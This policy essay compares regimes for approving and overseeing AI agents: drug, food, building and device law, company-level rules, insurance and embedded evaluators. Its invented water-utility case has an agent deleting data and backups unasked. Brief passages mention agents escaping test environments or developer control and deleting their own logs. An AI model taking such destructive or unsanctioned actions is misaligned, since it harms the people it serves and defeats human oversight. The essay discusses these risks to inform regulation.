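American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require official permission to speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and carry the burden of proof in court. If releasing a model counted as speech, as showing a film does, a rule that put the burden of proof on the developer would probably be unconstitutional. Anthropic's bill would be easier to defend, because the government would have to persuade a judge.

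It is not clear that releasing a model counts as protected speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which concerned export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. But the following year another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's replies as protected speech.

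An approval law would therefore have a better chance of surviving a free-speech challenge if it judged whether a model can break into networks or help make weapons, and ignored the political views in its output. It would also need short deadlines and quick access to a court. AI Now suggests that a rule that applies when a product is sold may be safer than one that applies when it is marketed, because advertising is a form of speech. Rules on what an agent does should be easier to defend than rules on what a chatbot tells people, since a command that deletes a database expresses very little.

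Congress would also have to define the regulator's power clearly. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear laws, so an agency that relied on a broad reading of an old law to regulate AI models would have a weak case in court.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell define approval as required testing plus a regulator's power of veto. They take no position on whether it is the best system even for drugs. They ask whether AI has the features that allow approval to work for drugs, and find that several are missing or weak.

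A drug regulator approves a particular molecule, and every pill sold under that approval contains it. But an AI product can change after approval if someone trains the model further on new data or a seller connects it to new tools, so the regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product.

After approval, a regulator may learn less from an agent's failures than from a drug's side effects. If a drug damages the livers of 50 patients, doctors know to watch everyone else who takes it, but if an agent deletes a database at one company, the cause may be a setting that no other customer uses. Agents from different sellers often share a model, though, so a regulator that recorded the exact model version in each incident could still find patterns.

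An unreleased model also poses risks that an unreleased drug usually doesn't. A failed drug normally sits on a shelf and is unlikely to be used, but a thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether large training runs, or the data centres that store the models, should need regulators' approval.

For some AI risks, experts can describe the harm but cannot give a reliable probability, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. There may also be harms that nobody has thought of yet. By contrast, researchers have studied drug-induced liver damage for decades and know how to detect it, roughly how often to expect it and what it does to patients.

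Running more tests helps with known types of failure but gives little information about types the tests leave out. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests of American financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

The incidents of 2026 added to the list of known failures that testers can check for, such as an agent leaving its test environment or attacking a real company by mistake. But a list drawn from past accidents will miss new kinds of failure, so the regulator would also need staff to look for them. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that a regulator would never approve any model if it banned every one for which someone could imagine a disaster.

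A dangerous drug mainly harms the people who take it, and the injuries usually stop when they stop taking it. Harm from AI can spread more widely, because an agent that attacks computer networks can hurt people who never chose to use it, and a stolen model can be copied in another country. An American approval system would not apply to a foreign developer that released a similar model, and strict rules might push some developers abroad.

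Carpenter and Ezell conclude that countries would need to coordinate their rules more closely for AI than they do for drugs. However, they also describe how European drug rules, which used to be looser than American ones, moved towards the stricter American system. This precedent is encouraging for supporters of approval before release.

A doctor decides whether a patient needs a prescription drug, and insurers can refuse to pay for one that doesn't work. No licensed professional decides whether an AI agent should have access to a customer's database. A regulator could examine the organisations that deploy agents, but many of those organisations know too little about the underlying model to test it properly.

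### Conditions for approval to work

Carpenter and Ezell do not think these problems permanently rule out approval. A regulator would need to identify the models and companies covered, have tests that measure defined risks, see the results, and be able to stop unapproved releases.

The first condition is close to being met for frontier models. Training one takes so much computing power that data centre operators can notice it, and only a few companies can afford it. The restrictions of June 2026 showed that the US government can, within days, stop the largest American developers from releasing a model. A smaller developer that modified a freely available model would be much harder to control.

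The tests and access to their results are bigger obstacles. Developers decide which internal tests to record and what to share. By contrast, Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that regulators receive hundreds of measurements from each bank every quarter. An AI regulator with a few hundred staff would depend heavily on what developers told it. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, which could reduce that dependence. But most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

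Carpenter and Ezell suggest starting with lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting, and learning from them. American drug law developed this way. A 1906 law let officials seize adulterated or mislabelled medicines. Safety review became mandatory after the sulfanilamide deaths, and proof of effectiveness after thalidomide. The drawback is that the country tightened the rules only after people had died. If the first serious AI accident were large enough, a later law would come too late for many people. A reasonable compromise would be to give the government emergency power now to block a model, and to require full approval only once regulators have tests that can support a decision.

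### Approving a model is different from approving an agent

A model and an agent built on it need different reviews.

| | Approving a model | Approving an agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer tests | Whether the model can do something dangerous, such as help make a weapon, and how well its safeguards work | Whether the agent does a stated job safely with particular tools and permissions |
| How many reviews | One for each major model | One for each product, or even each customer |
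| What the review can miss | A powerful password left on a customer's computer | Someone stealing the model and using it without the product's safeguards |

AI Now thinks the FDA's method works best for a finished application, because someone can check whether it works as intended. For the underlying model, it thinks a better example is how financial regulators handle risks to the whole banking system. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually opposes new technology rules, has also argued for regulating AI by sector instead of as a technology. The two groups disagree about how strict the rules should be, but both would look first at how people use a model.

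Approving general-purpose agents for each use could require far more reviews than approving models. If 10,000 customers each change their agent's tools or permissions four times a year, and each change needs approval, a regulator has 40,000 reviews to do annually, compared with 20 if it reviews only frontier models and developers release 20 a year. Approving only the seller's standard version would be manageable, but it would not cover the settings that customers choose.

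Approving models before release would not have saved PocketOS's database either. A reviewer might have found that Claude Opus 4.6 was sometimes too quick to delete things, but could not have known that the startup had left a token for its live systems where the agent could find it.

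## Each regime applied to one agent deployment

Officials have to review both an AI model and the customer deploying it to catch bad updates to the model and see how much access the customer gives its agent. Food, building, medical device and software law each focus on different parts of this problem.

| Question | Food | Buildings | Medical devices | Ordinary software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a duty? | Making or serving food | Construction, or a new use for a building | The purpose the maker states | A broken promise, or harm |
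| What must the firm show? | A clean site and, in factories, a hazard plan | That this design meets the code | Evidence matched to the risk | Usually nothing in advance |
| Who checks? | Public inspectors | Licensed designers and building inspectors | The FDA, or private certifiers in Europe | The maker, then perhaps a court |
| What happens after a change? | New recipes are free, but risky processes need permission | Revised plans, and a new certificate for a new use | A new review, unless an agreed plan covers the change | The maker decides |
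| What follows a failure? | Recall or closure | A halt to work, or a lost licence | Recall or loss of approval | Capped damages, orders, sometimes penalties |

### A water utility and its agent

In this invented case, a publicly owned American water utility serving 200,000 people buys a general-purpose agent to run its cloud account, which holds customers' bills, maintenance records and readings from water-quality sensors. One company builds both the agent and its model, and replaces the model every month. The pumps and chemical equipment are on a separate network, but the staff who control them rely on alarms from the cloud. To save time, the utility gives the agent an administrator's password, which lets it delete anything in the account, including the backups.

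In June an employee asks the agent to cut storage costs. The new model is more likely than the one used in May to delete files that look unused. It deletes the sensor readings and their backups, and the alarms stop. A disinfection fault goes unnoticed for two days, and 40 people fall ill. Narrower permissions, a backup the agent could not access or a more cautious model would each have prevented this.

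### What the older rules would catch

Under rules modelled on food law, the utility would register the agent and write a hazard plan. Anyone who listed what the agent could delete would probably notice the sensor readings, and a backup in an account that the agent cannot open would be a cheap remedy. If the June model caused accidents, the developer could withdraw it and use the register to find which customers to warn.

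But nobody would approve the plan in advance, so the utility could write a bad one. An inspector who came every three years, as the law requires for high-risk American food factories, would see only one of every 36 monthly models. A recall would stop further deletions but would not restore the data already lost.

A building department would closely review this particular deployment. Before switching the agent on, the utility would submit a plan of its cloud account, signed by a licensed professional, showing what the agent could read, change and delete. Few professionals would risk their licence by approving the use of an administrator's password for a job that needed much less access. An inspector could also require a test on a copy of the account.

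The signature would cover only what the agent can reach, which an engineer can check, because nobody can calculate from its design what it will do. June's update changes no permissions, so it would need no new permit. Suppose the law instead treated each update as a change to the plans, and a review took 20 weeks, the recent median for new high-rise blocks in England. The developer would have released four newer models before the utility could install the first. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, so if one in ten used an agent, officials would have to issue 5,000 permits for water alone. No licensed profession yet exists to sign the plans.

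Medical device rules would be the most likely to catch the bad update. The developer would have to state what the agent is for. If the developer named water utilities, the regulator would probably put the agent in a high risk class, because people's health depends on the alarms. The developer and regulator could then agree on a test for each month's model, such as running 3,000 trial jobs on copies of real systems without deleting anything it wasn't asked to delete.

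Even that test could miss a dangerous model. If the June model makes a serious unrequested deletion in one job out of 10,000, it has a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 trials. A utility that gives the agent 200 jobs a day would have about a 45% chance of at least one such deletion within the month. The copies would also need an administrator's password and alarms that depend on stored data to reproduce the conditions that made the accident possible. And if the developer sold the agent for general office work, nobody might have tested it for a water utility.

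Under ordinary software rules, the utility could install each model on the day of release, which is an advantage when an update fixes a security flaw. Nobody outside the two organisations would have to examine the agent before the accident. Afterwards, the utility could claim under its contract, residents could sue, and the state attorney general could investigate whether the developer had exaggerated the agent's safety. But because the deletion exposed no personal data, breach-notification laws would not require anyone to warn other customers, and a second utility could have the same accident a week later.

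### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes a law that would avoid the need to decide which updates count as new products. It would cover any company that spends more than a set amount a year on AI research or computing power, so a monthly update would not change whether the law applied. Its duties would concern how the company works, including how it protects its research secrets and watches for sabotage by insiders.

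They argue that rules based on a model's training are already failing. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, outperformed many larger models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly used too little computing power to fall under that year's California bill. Training is also hard to define. A developer may restart a failed run, use one model to write training data for another, or release a model that keeps learning from its work. They also object to rules based on use, because the cost of compliance discourages customers from adopting AI.

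American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, partly because their products change quickly. Some evidence suggests that outsiders can assess AI developers as companies too. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models to study the risks from agents working inside the companies. All four took part voluntarily, so the exercise does not show how a reluctant company would behave.

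The main objection is that this law would cover very few companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American developers at the frontier. The law would not cover a small firm that rents a model and sells an agent to utilities, or the utilities themselves. Even a well-run developer can sell an agent to a customer that gives the agent too much access. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not claim that company-level rules should be the only ones, and they leave open how demanding the duties should be.

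### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets". The government would set a target, such as a maximum rate of serious agent accidents, and license private companies to regulate developers so that they meet it. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The government would withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients had poor results. Private regulators could pay for experts whom public agencies struggle to hire, and would compete to find cheaper tests.

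The closest precedent, private building inspection in England, is discouraging because the inspectors had a commercial reason to keep clients. Judging regulators by results would help with common failures, such as deleted files, but much less with a disaster expected once in 50 years, because a lax regulator could operate for decades before its clients had one.

*Liability for Misuse of Models* describes a related plan by Ball, in which the federal government would license private bodies to set standards. Developers that met the standards would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The developer in the water case might then argue that the customer misused the agent by giving it an administrator's password.

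Under a self-regulatory organisation, developers could not choose their regulator. Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering one for AI. Its rules would have the force of law for all frontier developers, who could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. The best-known example is FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. The Cato Institute says that arrangement moves at the industry's pace and draws on its expertise.

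Critics fear that the AI industry would capture a self-regulatory body, or that the body would write stifling rules. Lawfare argues that careful governance design could limit both risks. Capture looks harder to prevent, because a handful of developers could dominate an AI body, whereas FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms.

### Compulsory insurance

A law could require developers, deployers or both to insure against harm caused by agents. Victims could then be compensated even if the firm responsible could not pay. Insurance could also make firms more careful if insurers check what their customers do.

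Suppose an accident like the one in June would cost the utility $5m and has a 2% chance of happening each year. An insurer would expect to pay $100,000 a year. A separate backup costs $20,000 a year and halves the expected loss. An insurer that inspects the backup could cut the premium by up to $50,000, which would give the utility a good reason to buy the backup. If the insurer didn't inspect, it would have to charge careful and careless utilities the same premium.

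American nuclear power is the usual precedent. Plant owners must carry about $500m of private insurance per site and pay into a shared pool after a serious accident, which brings the total to roughly $16bn. Congress capped the industry's liability at about that level, so the public bears the risk of a larger disaster.

Insurers may not offer this cover for AI agents, and if none did, a legal duty to hold it would amount to a ban. They have decades of records on fires and car crashes but little on agents, and one bad update could produce claims from thousands of customers in the same week. Some insurers have asked to exclude AI from their policies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) urges governments to decide on these requests quickly, and to require frontier companies that sell to government to have explicit cover for AI risks.

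### Identifiers and logs for agents

Some proposals would give each agent an identifier that other computers could read. It would point to the developer, the model version and the organisation using the agent. A cloud provider could record it beside every command, and investigators could check whether other utilities using the June model had lost data.

Identifiers for agents might help trace attacks like the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI did not connect to its own agents until four days after the victim announced it. Faster tracing has clearly helped with food, but there is little evidence yet about identifiers for agents. Criminals would not use them honestly, and an agent that has escaped its developer's control might not show one.

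Logs are useful even without a shared system of identifiers. The utility would need to keep them somewhere the agent could not reach, because an agent with an administrator's password can delete its own records. Detailed logs can contain customers' personal data, so the utility would have to protect the logs and decide how long to keep them.

### Official standards for agents

NIST, the US standards institute, began work in early 2026 on standards for agents, including ways to identify them and control what they may do. Singapore published a governance framework for agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access before deploying it, make named people responsible, and require human approval for important actions. A utility that followed this advice would probably not have given its agent an administrator's password.

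Both efforts are voluntary, but they could gain force if customers wrote them into contracts, insurers asked about them or judges treated them as evidence of reasonable care. Model building codes gain force in a similar way when states adopt them. It is too soon to know whether standards for agents will prevent accidents.

The objection to relying on standards is that they tend to be late or vague. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were not ready. Advice to require approval for "important" actions is quick to write, but someone at the utility would still have to recognise that deleting old sensor readings was important.

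### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, two developers began letting outside assessors work on their premises. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six METR staff had company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) noted that Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

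A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
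|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
| Redactions | Anthropic can remove sensitive information | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information |
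| Other limits on publishing | No company veto | Staff interviews need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its staff can publicly explain the conditions and limitations of their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment and can report which requests OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

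Transluce says its access is not "employee-level". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access in September, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of the pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had already said in September that it wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. A short delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could use, but harder to justify for a finding that managers ignored a warning.

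The first reports from METR's closer work with Anthropic suggest that the assessors can publicly disagree with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it found that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, which Anthropic had not concluded.

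However, outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic said it could help other developers move faster. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the tests.

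An earlier METR review had weaker legal terms but no redactions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but removed nothing. They had worked only from the company's internal risk report. Wider access gives assessors better evidence, but also more confidential information that they may be unable to publish.

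### How these assessors differ from public inspectors

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. But a bank cannot send its supervisors away, and a slaughterhouse cannot legally operate without meat inspectors. A month before Anthropic announced its terms, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. Gyges also thought METR had too few staff and was too close to the company. METR itself has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

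Gyges's point about authority still holds under the October terms, because METR can publish a warning but cannot stop a release. The argument about independence is weaker now that METR has publicly questioned Anthropic's judgement on the early-warning threshold, although one disagreement does not prove that METR would be as frank about something more damaging.

Public inspectors also have clearer standards to apply. A health inspector can put a thermometer in a refrigerator and compare the reading with a legal limit. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies also seldom make precise safety claims that an auditor could verify, so Cotra worries that talk of "auditing" is premature. Giving the assessors legal powers would not solve this, because an order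 to stop a release needs a test that the model has failed.

Assessors inside companies have an important advantage over a regulator that examines only finished products, because they can see problems that arise during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is not neutral, since it wants to do this work, but the timing of the incident supports its argument.

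An assessor at the developer might have noticed that the June model deleted files more readily, but would not have seen the utility's password or backups. The assessment might also have been out of date. Brundage and colleagues say that audit findings should lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change, and about four new models would arrive during a four-month study of this agent.

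### Dividing the duties

A sensible division gives each duty to whoever can see the risk and control it.

| Task | Developer | Utility, as deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Make narrow access the default | Grant only what the job needs |
| Deletions | Build an approval step that the agent cannot bypass | Keep it on, and have someone competent approve |
| Updates | Test each model, describe changes and keep the old version available | Try the new model on a copy first |
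| Backups and logs | Make the agent record its actions | Keep both where the agent cannot reach them |
| Accidents | Warn other customers and fix the model | Tell the developer and the authorities, and switch to manual checks |

The cloud provider could help by delaying permanent deletions, as Railway now does. If one company sold the agent and another built the model, they would need to agree in their contract who tests the combination after each update.

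Some of the utility's duties already exist. Federal law requires American water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess the risks to their operations, including their computer systems, and to certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every five years that they have done so. This agent would go through 60 new models between certifications. In 2023 the EPA told states to check water systems' cybersecurity during routine inspections, but it withdrew the instruction after several states and industry groups challenged it in court. In the EU, the AI Act will impose duties on both sides from December 2027 if the agent counts as a safety component of the water supply.

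Small utilities will have the most trouble carrying out their share of the duties. A town with two water operators may have nobody who can judge an agent's permissions, so safe defaults from the developer would protect the town better than a long list of requirements.

### Who would pay for the June accident

Suppose the utility pays the developer $400,000 a year, and the contract limits damages to one year's fees. The accident costs $10m in all.

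| Loss | Amount | Who would probably pay in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring data and alarms | $3m | The utility, less up to $400,000 from the developer |
| Bottled water and emergency testing | $2m | The utility |
| Residents' illnesses | $4m | The utility and the developer, if residents can prove fault |
| Cafés that had to close | $1m | Mostly the cafés |

The utility could try to escape the contract's limit by proving gross negligence, as Delta is attempting with CrowdStrike. The utility's case would be stronger if the developer's tests had shown that the June model deleted too much. The developer would reply that the utility had handed over an administrator's password and kept its backups in the same account.

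The residents signed no contract with the developer, so the limit does not bind them, and the economic loss rule does not block claims for illness. If a court put 70% of the blame on the utility and 30% on the developer, the developer would owe $1.2m for the illnesses. With the $400,000, it would pay $1.6m, or 16% of the total. That share could change if the two organisations have agreed that one will reimburse the other for such claims. Many states also limit damages against public bodies, which would give residents more reason to pursue the developer. Courts would probably reject most of the cafés' claims because the cafés lost only money.

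In the EU, the new Product Liability Directive would let residents claim compensation for harm caused by a defective agent without proving that the developer was careless. The developer could not reduce what it owed them by pointing to the utility's mistakes, although it might recover part of the money from the utility afterwards. Whether the utility could recover its own $5m loss would still depend on its contract and national law.

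Insurance might cover some of the American utility's share, unless its policy excludes AI. The utility has no shareholders, so it would have to recover the rest through water bills or local taxes.
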